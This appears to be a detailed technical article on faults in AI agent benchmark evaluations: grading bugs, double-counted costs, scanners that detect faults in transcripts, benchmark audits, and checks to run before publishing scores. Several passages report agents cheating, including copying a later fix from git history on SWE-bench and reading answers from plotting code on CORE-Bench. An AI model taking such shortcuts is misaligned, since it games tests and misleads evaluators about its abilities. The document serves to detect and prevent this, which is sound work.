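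As of November 3, HAL had not recalculated the costs or changed the archives, and the old scores remained on the leaderboard. The developers of TAU-bench and τ²-bench had not replied to Liu's reports. A contributor had written a fix for the telecom check, but the developers had not merged it.

The maintainers reproduced the HAL errors, which is strong evidence that the errors are real. They did this before Liu's correction of November 2, so their reproduction does not directly confirm the later figure of 51%. Liu also recalculated the HAL results with separately written code, which protects against programming mistakes but not against a wrong rule, such as looking for the grader's actions only at the end of a record.

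The evidence for τ²-bench comes from Liu alone, but the scripts are public, so anyone can repeat the analysis. In one check, Liu's re-grade gave Claude Opus 4.5 a banking score of 0.2474, matching the official 24.74%.

The audit had one author and covered only two leaderboards, both of which publish unusually complete records. If a leaderboard publishes only scores, it could contain the same errors and outsiders would be unable to find them. Liu adds that none of the four errors changes which generation of models is stronger, so they matter mainly for closer comparisons between models, scaffolds and costs.

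### Scoring faults in CORE-Bench and HCAST

Evaluators found faults in the grading rules of two other benchmarks in 2025. In December, Kapoor explained Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 42% to 95% on CORE-Bench in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Switching to the Claude Code scaffold raised the score to 78%, and correcting the grading added the rest.

The main fault was in how the grader handled small numerical differences. The developers had run each task three times by hand and accepted answers within a 95% prediction interval, a range meant to contain the result of a further run. For three results with mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, the standard interval is

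$$\bar{x} \pm 4.30\, s \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{3}}.$$

If all three runs give the same result, $s$ is zero and the interval has no width, so the grader rejects an answer that differs only far past the decimal point. Some task descriptions also had more than one valid interpretation, but the grader accepted only one.

The HAL team checked Opus 4.5's answers to eight affected tasks by hand and marked them all correct. It removed a ninth task because a required dataset was no longer online. HAL's *Claude Code* page gives the original score as 77.78%, or 35 of 45 tasks, which means ten failures. Accepting eight answers and removing one task should leave one failure, but the announcement reports two. The discrepancy changes the score by only about 2 percentage points.

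A larger concern is that the announcement describes manual grading for only one agent. On the same page, Claude Opus 4.1 with Claude Code scores 42.22%, apparently from the automatic grader. The 95% for Opus 4.5 is the better estimate of what that agent can do, but 77.78% is fairer to compare with 42.22%. Checking only the tasks an agent failed also biases the result, because the review can raise the score but never lower it.

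Kapoor believes many such faults appear only once agents become capable. The best accuracy was around 20% when the team built the benchmark, so few agents got far enough to be affected by an overly strict grader. Opus 4.5 often solved tasks with a correct method that the developers hadn't anticipated. If this pattern is common, strict grading will understate the best agents' ability most and make the gap between them and weaker agents look smaller than it is.

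According to Kirgis and colleagues, who cite a post by METR, a scoring bug in HCAST led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. HCAST is a set of software tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do autonomously and uses the tasks to estimate a model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. Kirgis and colleagues do not specify whether the 16% refers to the model's success rate or its time horizon.

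METR (2026) released a revised set of tasks in January, removing 15 of the original 170 and updating 53. It says it generally made these changes because a task's description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on, or its scoring had errors. GPT-5's time horizon then rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 289 to 320. These increases don't isolate the effect of the scoring errors, because METR also added 73 tasks and moved to a different evaluation framework.

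METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had an earlier estimate, and its comparison has no new figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR labels the old results version 1.0 and the new ones version 1.1, and publishes them side by side for models that have both. Readers comparing two models should use the same version for both, even if one also has a newer estimate.

### Checks for each error

HAL's records had no simple label for graded episodes, so Liu had to infer the graded fraction mainly from the reference actions that the grader left in them. If developers remove those actions from future records, readers will no longer be able to estimate the fraction this way. The harness should therefore record whether the grader ran and whether it returned a result, so that the leaderboard can show the graded fraction beside each score.

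Evaluators should calculate costs from top-level log entries only, or count each response identifier once. Liu recommends also reporting the total of all entries divided by the top-level total. A ratio of exactly 2 almost certainly means double-counting, and a ratio between 1 and 2 suggests that only some calls have duplicate entries. Evaluators can also compare their total with the provider's bill, though the bill may be lower because of discounts for cached text, which HAL's published costs don't include.

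Each logged action needs a label showing whether it came from the agent, the simulated customer or the grader. Running the reference actions in a separate copy of the environment is safer still, because they then never enter the agent's record. If an existing archive has no labels, the evaluator has to recover the agent's actions from the raw model outputs.

Every score should come with the versions of the grading code and task data that produced it. Before re-grading old transcripts with new code, an evaluator can check that the original version reproduces the original scores. After the re-grade, a list of every task whose result changed will reveal changes that cancel out in the average. The re-grading command should stop if too many tool results differ from those in the original transcript. A contributor to τ²-bench has proposed an optional limit of this kind. The benchmark keeps results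 from its 2.0.0 release on a separate tab from earlier ones.

Corrections also need to reach people who have already copied the data. Liu suggests putting a machine-readable list of known errors inside the dataset, with the affected records and instructions for correcting them. Future downloads would include the corrections, but people with older copies would still have to check for an update.

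## How reliably automated scanners find these faults

Large evaluations produce too much text for people to read in full. Mohl and colleagues cite figures of between 100 million and a billion tokens per task for some runs. Evaluators therefore rely on scanners, such as the one used to find refusals on Cybench. That scanner was almost always right, but refusals are easy to recognise. Scanners are much less reliable at finding faults in the benchmark itself, which requires knowing how the benchmark should work.

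### Four scanners and their human graders

Mohl and colleagues built scanners for four types of fault:

| Fault | What the scanner looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | Information that lets an agent pass without doing the task | A solution file in the environment |
| Tool failure | A required tool or service that doesn't work | A website that no longer exists |
| Ambiguous answer format | Missing instructions on format, units or precision | "75%" fails because the grader expects 0.75 |
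| Vulnerability to guessing | So few plausible answers that a guess can succeed | An agent can't read a plot, sees two countries in the data and picks one |

They started from the 30 task and grading criteria in Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist and judged 11 of them particularly suitable for transcript analysis. Many of the others depend on things a transcript doesn't contain, such as the final state of a database.

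Each scanner is a prompt that the researchers gave to both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models used the same 0 to 3 scale as the human graders. A 2 is a clear fault that doesn't seem to affect the validity of the result, and a 3 is a fault that changes pass rates. The published accuracy figures count either score as a flag.

The researchers developed the prompts on transcripts from SWE-bench Verified, CORE-Bench, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and two machine-learning benchmarks. Because the transcripts contained few clear faults, the researchers planted some, for example by giving an agent the correct answer and telling it to keep this secret. The agents often attempted the task honestly anyway, and some failed. The researchers then froze the prompts and tested them, without planting faults, on KernelBench, τ²-bench, CVE-Bench and new tasks from SWE-bench Verified and CORE-Bench.

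Five people graded the transcripts, aiming to read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged ones per benchmark, because a random sample of the test set would have contained too few faults to show how many the scanners missed. Mohl and colleagues then weighted each graded transcript by the number of transcripts it represented. If a scanner flags 100 of 500 transcripts and people read 25 from each group, each flagged transcript counts as 4 and each unflagged one as 16.

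This correction can change a result substantially. GPT-5.4's scanner for ambiguous formats caught 14 of the 20 faults in the graded sample (70%), but the six it missed represented many unread transcripts, so the corrected detection rate is 25%.

Graders could see the scanners' output for the test set but not for the development set. Most scores were similar or slightly lower on the development set, although one would expect them to be higher there because the researchers tuned the prompts on those transcripts. Seeing the output may therefore have swayed the test-set grades a little towards it, although the two sets also contain different benchmarks.

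### Results by fault type

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of faulty transcripts that a scanner flags. Specificity is the share of sound transcripts that it leaves alone, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. With true and false positives and negatives written as $TP$, $FP$, $TN$ and $FN$,

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \quad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP}, \quad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}.$$

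F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so it is low if either of them is low.

| Fault | Scanner model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Guessing | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Access to the answer | GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Access to the answer | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
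| Answer format | GPT-5.4 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Answer format | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Tool failure | GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Tool failure | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

GPT-5.4's scanner for tool failures looks respectable if you read only its sensitivity and specificity. Its precision $P$ follows from its F1 score and its sensitivity $S$:

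$$P = \frac{F_1 \times S}{2S - F_1} = \frac{0.27 \times 0.74}{1.48 - 0.27} \approx 0.165.$$

Only about one flag in six is correct, because real tool faults are rare. The figures imply that about 28 transcripts in 1,000 contain one. The scanner flags 21 of those 28, but it also flags 11% of the 972 sound transcripts, which adds 107 false alarms. Accuracy alone means very little here, because a scanner that never flagged anything would classify 97% of these transcripts correctly.

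The same figures are more favorable when the scanner is used to choose which transcripts to read. An evaluator who reads only the 128 flagged transcripts out of 1,000 finds three quarters of the faults. The 12.8% flag rate would be a poor estimate of how common tool faults are. These results rest on only 10 confirmed tool faults, and the 95% interval for the scanner's sensitivity runs from 0.42 to 1.

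Mohl and colleagues report that combining the two models often worked better than using either alone, but F1 improved only for answer formats, where accepting a flag from either model raised it from 0.37 to 0.40. Accepting either model's flags mainly helps by reducing the number of missed faults, but it also produces more false alarms.

### False alarms and confirmed faults

Many false alarms came from missing context. CORE-Bench leaves Python packages out of the environment because installing them is part of the task. GPT-5.4 often flagged the resulting errors as tool failures, while Sonnet 4.6 identified them as intended. In CVE-Bench, the agents' task includes finding information they shouldn't have. The scanners misclassified this as searching for leaked answers and flagged almost every transcript.

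The role labels in a transcript can also mislead a scanner. In one τ²-bench transcript, the messages labelled "assistant" came from the simulated customer, who asked which order contained a tablet. The agent replied with the order number. GPT-5.4 mistook this reply for a leaked answer and scored the transcript 3, while Sonnet 4.6 and the human grader scored it 0.

Describing the benchmark in the scanner's prompt would probably prevent many of these mistakes, though nobody has measured how many. Mohl and colleagues did not try to maximize their scanners' performance, so they regard their results as a reasonable lower bound.

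The scanners also found real faults that the researchers think would be hard to find by reading transcripts at random. One CORE-Bench task requires the agent to run three scripts and report the label of a line in the final plot. GPT-5.4 read the label in the plotting script's code without running any of the scripts. The human grader gave this a 3. Such shortcuts were common at the benchmark's easy and medium levels.

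Many CORE-Bench answers also come from a small set of possible values, such as colours or axis labels. Some agents correctly guessed that a p-value would be "<0.05" because papers often report that. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had reported either weakness before. They don't estimate how much these shortcuts raise CORE-Bench scores. Doing so would require rerunning the benchmark with the labels removed from the code.

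On SWE-bench Verified, a scanner flagged Sonnet 4.6 for using the leak through git history. While working on a bug in Django, a web framework, the agent found the later fix in the history and noted that its copy of the code didn't include it yet. It then submitted the same fix, including the explanatory comments.

A scanner can find a shortcut only if an agent takes it or comes across it. Many agents that had a planted answer didn't visibly use it, so a shortcut can easily stay hidden. Mohl and colleagues suggest also running agents that deliberately look for ways to cheat, which should expose more shortcuts in fewer transcripts.

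### How many transcripts to check

Suppose an evaluator checks a batch of transcripts and finds no faults. How large must the batch be to rule out a fault rate of 5% or more? If 5% of transcripts are faulty and the checker has sensitivity $S$, each transcript has a probability of $0.05S$ of yielding a fault. The probability of finding nothing in $n$ transcripts is then $(1-0.05S)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

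$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.05S)}.$$

$n$ is about 75 for a human grader with a sensitivity of 0.8 and about 120 for a scanner with a sensitivity of 0.5. The formula assumes that people check every flag, so that no false alarm counts as a fault.

Mohl and colleagues chose 0.5 as a conservative value for scanners, but five of their eight scanners scored lower. An evaluator would need about 240 transcripts with GPT-5.4's answer-format scanner, which scored 0.25, and about 350 with Sonnet 4.6's tool-failure scanner, which scored 0.17.

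The formula also assumes that transcripts are independent, but many faults belong to a task and affect every attempt at it. Suppose 120 transcripts come from 12 tasks with 10 attempts each, and each task has a 5% chance of being faulty. The chance that all 12 tasks are sound is $0.95^{12} \approx 54\%$, so more than half the time even a perfect reader would find no faults. Mohl and colleagues expect their assumptions to have a modest effect, which is reasonable if most transcripts come from different tasks. With repeated attempts, the number of different tasks matters more than the number of transcripts. To rule out faults in 5% of tasks with 95% confidence, a perfect reader would need transcripts from 59 different tasks.

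### Auditing the task files

An auditor can also check a benchmark's files for faults before any agent runs. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced BenchGuard, which prompts a language model to find contradictions between a task's instruction, reference solution, grading script and environment settings. In one task from ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis, it found that the instruction named one data file but the reference solution read another, which several rounds of human review had missed.

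BenchGuard can also use evidence from a run, including the program an agent wrote, its result and the grading log. With this evidence, Claude Opus 4.6 found 11 of 12 known faults in ScienceAgentBench instead of 10, which raised its recall from 83.3% to 91.7%. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 improved more, each going from 7 to 10. BenchGuard's own audit had discovered all 12 faults, so the true recall could be much lower.

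A stricter test used BixBench, a bioinformatics benchmark in which independent experts had identified 24 faults. Opus 4.6 found 13 of them from the task files alone. Given summaries of agents' runs as well, it found only 8, while Gemini 3.0 Flash improved from 11 to 16. Tu and colleagues think summaries carry less useful information than complete programs. That could explain a small gain, but it doesn't explain why Opus found fewer faults with the summaries than without them.

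*Auto Benchmark Audit* works on a much larger scale. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. Claude Code flagged a major issue in 25.7% of the tasks, with rates ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment.

These percentages are flag rates, so they include false alarms. When people reviewed 56 of the major issues, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. If 73% held everywhere, removing false alarms would reduce the 25.7% to about 19%, and counting missed faults would raise it again. The reviewed issues came from only 12 benchmarks, which developers commonly use for leading models. In other benchmarks, the audit sometimes flagged nearly every task, such as 197 of 200 in BenchmarkCards. One fault may affect all of those tasks,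 or the auditor may have misunderstood the format, as the scanners did with CVE-Bench.

The best evidence on missed faults comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose maintainers had proposed fixes without seeing the audit by Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues later compared 21 of the faults behind those fixes with the audit's findings. The audit, which in this case also included transcripts, had found 14 of the faults and partially matched another three.

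Wang and colleagues audited tasks from eight benchmarks with and without transcripts. Using transcripts raised the share of tasks found to have a major issue by about 8.5 percentage points on average. Of the major issues found with transcripts, the audit without them rated only 53% as major and missed or downgraded the rest, though Wang and colleagues see the overlap as substantial. Some of the disagreement may be noise between runs, which they could have measured by repeating the same audit.

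### A simple rule against a model judge

A few lines of code can detect some faults better than a language model. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) ran 2,160 customer-service episodes on the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench. A model judge read each transcript and decided whether the agent had succeeded. A simple rule compared whether the task's reference actions included a change to the database with whether the agent made one.

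Two people labelled 120 of the episodes without seeing any evaluator's verdict. In 11 of them, the agent had made a change that the airline's or shop's policy forbade, such as cancelling a flight that wasn't eligible for cancellation. The conversations often ended politely, and the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, passed all 11. The next table shows results for judges that received the complete transcripts:

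| Check | Forbidden changes caught (of 11) | Wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 11 | 24 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 11 | 51 | 40 |
| τ²-bench's own grader | 11 | 40 | 9 |

The rule gets a perfect result in the first column by definition, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task expected none, and the rule flags every such change. The column is therefore little evidence that the rule works well, though it is still good evidence against the judges.

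The second column is a fairer comparison. It covers every episode in which the agent made a wrong decision about changing the database, including failing to make a required change or making the wrong one. The rule caught fewer than half of these because it can't distinguish a correct booking from an incorrect one. GPT-5.6 Sol caught more, but it also marked more correct episodes as failures. The rule also had information that the judges lacked about whether each task called for a change. This information comes from the reference actions, so the rule will be wrong wherever those actions are wrong.

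The original judge gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of all episodes but agreed with the benchmark's grader on only 56.2%. Running a judge twice therefore tests its consistency but doesn't show whether its verdicts are correct.

A judge can also be consistently too strict. *PROBE* (2026) compared a model judge with two human annotators on about 200 possible policy violations. The judge flagged 77% of them and the humans 20%. The judge raised 121 false alarms and missed 4 violations, so fewer than one in four of its flags was right. An evaluator can't assume that a judge errs in a particular direction. When Im added the policy document to GPT-5.6 Sol's prompt, the model went from fairly balanced errors to severe strictness.

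### The regress and cost objection

A sceptic could object that a model judge would need checking too, because its own prompt, settings and input data can contain the same kinds of fault as the evaluation it checks. A second judge, added to check the first, could have the same faults, and each extra judge adds to the evaluator's costs.

These faults recur in practice. In part of Im's experiment, another model reviewed each database change before the agent made it, but received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail episode, the reviewer rejected a valid change five times, mostly because it could not confirm that the order was still pending. The order's status was at character 950 of the tool result, past the cutoff. Im later found the same kind of truncation in the material prepared for the human annotators and fixed it before they started.

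Tu and colleagues used a language model to judge whether BenchGuard's findings matched the 24 faults experts had identified. BenchGuard's five auditors together were credited with finding 20, 19 or 17 of them, depending on which of three models did the matching. The researchers checked by hand every exact match behind the published figure of 20 and found no mistakes.

That check suggests that a scanner doesn't have to be trustworthy if it points to evidence a person can verify. When a scanner flags the copied Django fix, the reader can look up the command, its output and the submitted code instead of relying on the scanner's verdict. The regress in the objection ends when someone checks this evidence. It can end even sooner for a rule, because anyone can read the rule's code.

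This reply works for flags but not for misses, because nothing in an unflagged transcript is marked for a reviewer to check. To trust a clean result, an evaluator needs to know the scanner's sensitivity, which requires people to grade unflagged transcripts too. People also disagree with each other: Im's two annotators gave the same answer on policy compliance in only 74% of episodes, even after meeting to align their criteria. None of the judges was more accurate on that question than a rule that always answered "compliant".

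Cost is a weak objection to scanning task files. BenchGuard audited 50 BixBench tasks with five models for under $15. The models produced 272 findings that matched none of the faults experts had identified, and a person sorted these findings in less than an hour. The review found strong signs of a fault in five more tasks. However, the reviewer spent an average of about 13 seconds on each finding and may have dismissed some real faults.

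Checking logs with rules is much cheaper than having a language model read the transcripts. In Im's study, GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts cost about 3 cents per episode, or $63 for all 2,160, compared with about $88 for running the episodes and judging them with the smaller model. The verdicts would cost far more for agents that use millions of tokens. Liu says the checks that would have exposed the errors on HAL and τ²-bench are even smaller than the fixes. It therefore makes sense to save language models for faults that require interpretation.

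Measuring how many faults a scanner misses takes the most work. Mohl and colleagues estimate that a useful measure of sensitivity requires about 100 confirmed faults, and their own test sets contained between 10 and 62 of each type. If 28 transcripts in 1,000 have a tool fault, people would have to read about 3,600 randomly chosen transcripts to find 100. A scanner's developers could do this once and share the result, but it would apply to other benchmarks only if the scanner's sensitivity were about the same on them. The confusion over CVE-Bench and τ²-bench suggests that sensitivity will often differ between benchmarks.

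## Checks to run before reporting a result

Published guidance covers most of the checks needed after a run. Dubois and colleagues explain how to prepare and sample the logs. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, uses language models to help review transcripts. NVIDIA's *Rollout Health Checks* lists automatic tests for problems such as unreadable records and failed model calls.

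The table lists these checks in order. That order and the conditions for stopping publication are a synthesis of this guidance and the faults that evaluators have documented, not an established standard. Quick checks of recorded fields come first because reading transcripts is of little use if the run had the wrong settings.

| Check | Fields in an Inspect log | Stop publication if |
|---|---|---|
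| 1. Compare resolved configurations | `task_version`, `task_args`, `config`, `model_generate_config`, `config_updates`, `packages`, `revision` | A setting that could affect the score differs by accident |
| 2. Confirm that every task and repeat is present | `sample_ids`, `epochs`, each episode's `id` and `epoch` | An episode is missing or appears twice |
| 3. Count errors, limit hits and ungraded episodes for each model | `error`, `error_retries`, `limit`, `scores`, `model_fallbacks` | The affected episodes could overturn the claim |
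| 4. Check the prompt against the tools and the grader | Raw requests, `scorers` | An agent that follows the prompt fails |
| 5. Read a sample of transcripts | `messages`, `scores`, `turn_count`, `error` | A grade contradicts what the agent did |
| 6. Run scanners and verify their flags | `messages`, `events` | A person confirms a fault whose effect nobody has measured |
| 7. Recompute the score | Each episode's `scores` and `invalidation` | The result differs from the figure in the summary |

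An evaluator who finds a fault during one of these checks does not report the score until someone has fixed the fault or worked out how much it could change the result.

### Comparing configurations

An evaluator can change some Inspect settings, such as the token limit, during a run, so comparing the settings at launch would miss these changes. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the reference for Inspect's log format, describes two functions, `effective_eval_config` and `effective_generate_config`, that return the settings as they stood at the end of the run. Those values may be wrong for episodes that finished earlier, so each episode has its own record of the token, message and time limits it ran under.

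In the log, `task_args_passed` lists the arguments the evaluator typed for a task, and `task_args` also includes the defaults. A changed default appears only in `task_args`, so that is the list to compare. The log also records the version of each software package and the commit, an identifier for one saved state of the evaluation code. If the field `dirty` is true, the code had changes not saved in the commit, so two runs with the same commit may have used different code.

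When a setting is left blank in two runs, the fields in the logs match even if the provider changed its default between the runs. Setting important values explicitly is safer. For settings left blank, comparing the run dates with the provider's announcements can show whether the default changed.

Some difference between two scores is normal even when the configurations match. For two runs of the same size, the threshold for treating a difference as noise should be about 2.8 times the standard error of one score, because both scores vary. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* advises about two standard errors, which is too low for this comparison. With 500 independent episodes and a pass rate of 40%, one score has a standard error of 2.2 points, so a difference of less than about 6 points could easily be chance.

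### Counting the episodes

A run of 100 tasks with five attempts at each should contain 500 episodes, one for each combination of task and attempt number. The expected number has to come from the benchmark, because if someone cut the run to 50 tasks while debugging, the log would still contain every episode the run was set to produce. The Inspect framework records such a cut in the `limit` and `sample_id` fields of the run's configuration.

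Dubois and colleagues also check that every combination of model and evaluation has the same number of episodes. If every model took the same evaluations, the total number of episodes should be a multiple of the number of models, which takes seconds to check.

UK AISI advises checking that a log's status is "success" before analysing it. Even then, some episodes may lack a grade. If the evaluator has configured Inspect never to fail a run because of errors, the run can end in "success" even though some episodes failed.

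Few tools make the third check easy. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) audited 50 popular code repositories for training or evaluating agents and found that none reports the number of failed, crashed or skipped episodes alongside the headline score. The audit split one repository in two, giving 51 entries. Of these, 31 drop failures without a visible count, 11 absorb them into the score, and 9 log them elsewhere.

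The pattern of the errors suggests their cause. Failures that recur in every attempt at a task often mean the task itself is broken, and NVIDIA includes a test for them. Errors that hit many unrelated tasks within the same hour are more likely to come from the provider. Inspect helps identify these by recording the status code of each request to most major providers, including those it retried.

The number of errors that should stop publication depends on how far apart the models score. Forty ungraded episodes out of 500 hardly matter if the next model is 20 points behind, but they could reverse the ranking if it is two points behind.

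### Prompts, transcripts and flags

The fourth check is to compare the tools, submission method, answer format and limits described in the prompt with those in the run. CAISI also found conflicts between the rules in its prompts and the rules it meant to enforce. Its Cybench prompt didn't forbid agents from looking up flags or walkthroughs online. Its CVE-Bench prompt forbade looking up further details of a vulnerability, although CAISI thought it reasonable for an agent to download the program's source code, as a human researcher would.

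Such rules make the score depend partly on how a model interprets them. CAISI rewrote its prompts to contain all the rules it intended to enforce and no others. The new prompts also reduced false alarms in its transcript review, because the reviewing models now had a statement of what the agent was allowed to do.

For the fifth check, Dubois and colleagues recommend choosing transcripts by score, length and error, and reading only the start and end of some of them. In a run of 500 episodes, a reasonable selection might be:

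- one episode for each distinct error message
- the ten shortest passes, where the agent may have found a shortcut
- the ten longest failures, where it may have been stuck on a broken tool
- ten episodes from tasks that the agent sometimes passed and sometimes failed
- twenty episodes chosen at random

The numbers are only illustrative. The random episodes are important because the others were chosen for looking odd and can't show how common a fault is. Twenty random episodes are too few to rule out, with 95% confidence, a fault that affects 5% of episodes. That takes about 60, even if the reader misses no faults.

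Scanners can search the remaining transcripts. CAISI started with scanners that deliberately flagged too much, such as every successful solution that differed from the expected one, and then removed the false alarms. It ran several models independently and used their disagreements to find unclear rules. It also gave the scanners the intended solution and examples of what not to flag, and had them return message numbers so that a person could go straight to the evidence.

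When a person confirms that an agent cheated, the evaluator has to decide how to score the affected episodes. CAISI suggests discarding them if violations are rare, and adding a model judge that marks them as failures if violations are common. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 episodes, 10 of them by cheating. Its score is 40/90, or 44.4%, if the evaluator discards the 10, and 40/100, or 40%, if they count as failures. Discarding them assumes that the agent would have passed 44.4% of those tasks honestly, which is doubtful if it cheated because it was stuck. Counting them as failures is the better default if the prompt stated the rules clearly. A judge that does this automatically will also fail honest episodes that it flags by mistake, so a person should check its flags first.

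### Three scores from one invented run

In a hypothetical run of 500 episodes, 460 reached the grader and 184 of those passed. The 40 that didn't reach the grader crashed or lost their connection to the provider.

| Treatment of the 40 ungraded episodes | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 184/500 | 36.8% |
| Leave them out | 184/460 | 40.0% |
| Count them as passes | (184 + 40)/500 | 44.8% |

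If all 500 episodes were graded, the score would be between 36.8% and 44.8%. This range is 8 points wide because 8% of the episodes have no grade. It accounts only for the missing grades, not for sampling error.

The 40.0% may look like a sensible compromise, but it is right only if 16 of the 40 missing episodes would have passed. Suppose that half of the episodes are on easy tasks and half on hard ones, and that all 40 crashes happened on hard tasks. A possible breakdown is:

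| Tasks | Episodes | Graded | Passed | Pass rate among graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 250 | 250 | 142 | 56.8% |
| Hard | 250 | 210 | 42 | 20.0% |
| All | 500 | 460 | 184 | 40.0% |

If the missing hard episodes had also passed 20% of the time, they would have added 8 passes, for a score of 192/500, or 38.4%. The graded-only score is too high because easy tasks make up more than half of the graded episodes.

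The error grows with the number of crashes. Suppose a second model is as good as the first on both easy and hard tasks but crashes in 125 of the hard episodes. It passes 142 easy and 25 hard episodes, so its graded-only score is 167/375, or 44.5%, which is 4.5 points higher than the first model's. If crashes counted as failures, the second model would appear to be worse, at 33.4% against 36.8%.

A real comparison on SWE-bench Verified shows a smaller effect. Masters and colleagues compared two scaffolds, SWE-agent and Agentless, both using the same version of GPT-4o. SWE-agent submitted no solution for 50 of the 500 tasks and Agentless for 4. Agentless led by 15.6 points when these tasks were counted as failures and by 13.3 points when they were excluded. An agent that runs normally and submits nothing has failed the task, so 15.6 is the better figure unless something outside the agent prevented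 the submissions.

The evaluator should calculate all three scores from the individual episodes. A short separate script that counts planned, graded and passed episodes is a better test than Inspect's `recompute_metrics` function. That function is useful after a correction, but it applies the same averaging rules as the original summary and would repeat any problem with them.

### Rules for reruns and exclusions

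An evaluator who has seen the scores may be quicker to find a reason to rerun a disappointing episode than a surprisingly good one. Evaluators should therefore write down the rules for reruns and exclusions before anyone looks at the scores, and apply the same rules to every model.

Retrying only the failures inflates a score even if the agent doesn't improve. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of passing each episode. It passes about 200 out of 500. If the evaluator then retries the 300 failures and keeps any passes, about 120 more episodes pass, and the score rises to 320/500, or 64%. In general, an agent that passes with probability $p$ gets a score of

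$$p + (1-p)\,p = 1-(1-p)^2.$$

The second term on the left is the inflation. It peaks at 25 points when $p$ is 50% and is zero on tasks that the agent always passes or always fails.

Rerunning only failed episodes can inflate the score, even when it looks like a reasonable repair. Suppose an agent passes 40% of 500 episodes, and 150 of the 500 contain a tool error that has no effect on the outcome. About 60 of those 150 pass and 90 fail. An evaluator who reads only failed transcripts finds the 90 and reruns them. About 36 now pass, which raises the score to 236/500, or 47.2%. If the evaluator had rerun all 150, about 60 would have passed and the score would have stayed near 40%.

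Even a rule that reruns only ungraded episodes can inflate the score, if the crashes depend on what the agent does. Suppose that on each attempt the agent passes 40% of the time, fails 30% of the time, and otherwise chooses a method that uses too much memory and crashes. If the evaluator reruns every crash until all episodes have a grade, the pass rate becomes

$$\frac{0.40}{0.40+0.30} \approx 57\%.$$

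Rerunning a crashed episode can replace the agent's bad choices with a new attempt, so it is safest to rerun automatically only if the cause was outside the agent's control, such as a provider outage. If the agent crashed by exceeding a memory limit that is part of the test, the episode is a failure. If the limit was a mistake, correcting it changes the configuration, and every model needs a complete new run.

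For the invented run, the written rule might be to rerun once each episode that ended in a provider error, and to count every other ungraded episode as a failure. Suppose 30 of the 40 ungraded episodes had provider errors and 10 had crashes that the agent may have caused. All 30 reruns are graded, and 9 pass. The score is now 193/500, or 38.6%. Counting the 10 crashes as passes gives an upper bound of 203/500, or 40.6%, so the reruns narrowed the range from 8 points to 2.

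Where possible, evaluators should decide which tasks to exclude before running any agents. For example, they can exclude any task whose reference solution fails in their environment. If they find a fault later, they should search all the tasks for it, including those that agents passed, and publish the scores with and without the affected tasks.

### What Inspect does with errors

According to UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry*, Inspect by default ends the run at the first error and does not retry the episode. An evaluator can instead set a tolerance, such as `fail_on_error=0.1`, which fails the run only when more than 10% of episodes have errors. Episodes with errors get no score unless the evaluator turns on `score_on_error`, which grades whatever the agent had done before the error.

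With `retry_on_error`, Inspect retries an episode that hits an error and records each earlier error in `error_retries`. Each record goes back only to the last model call before the error, so a reader can see what broke but usually can't tell whether the abandoned attempt was likely to pass.

A retry can also discard a finished attempt because grading failed. UK AISI warns that if the connection to a grader model fails and causes a scoring error, `retry_on_error` can rerun the whole episode, including the agent's work. Re-grading the saved attempt avoids this, provided the grader doesn't need an environment that has since been shut down.

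An evaluator can resume an interrupted run with the `eval-retry` command, which reuses the completed episodes and writes a new log, leaving the old one in place. Inspect matches old episodes to tasks by task identifier. If the identifiers are just positions in a list and the evaluator's own code has shuffled the list, Inspect can attach a reused result to the wrong task. UK AISI therefore recommends giving every task an explicit identifier. Inspect does not reuse results if its own function shuffled the list, but it cannot detect shuffling by other code.

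If the whole process crashes, Inspect can recover completed episodes from a temporary database that it keeps for three days. It normally marks unfinished episodes for a rerun, but some hang every time, so an evaluator can choose to close them as errors instead. The recovered log can then have the status "success" even though its slowest episodes have no score, which is another way for hard tasks to drop out of the average. UK AISI provides an optional cap on how many episodes an evaluator can close this way.

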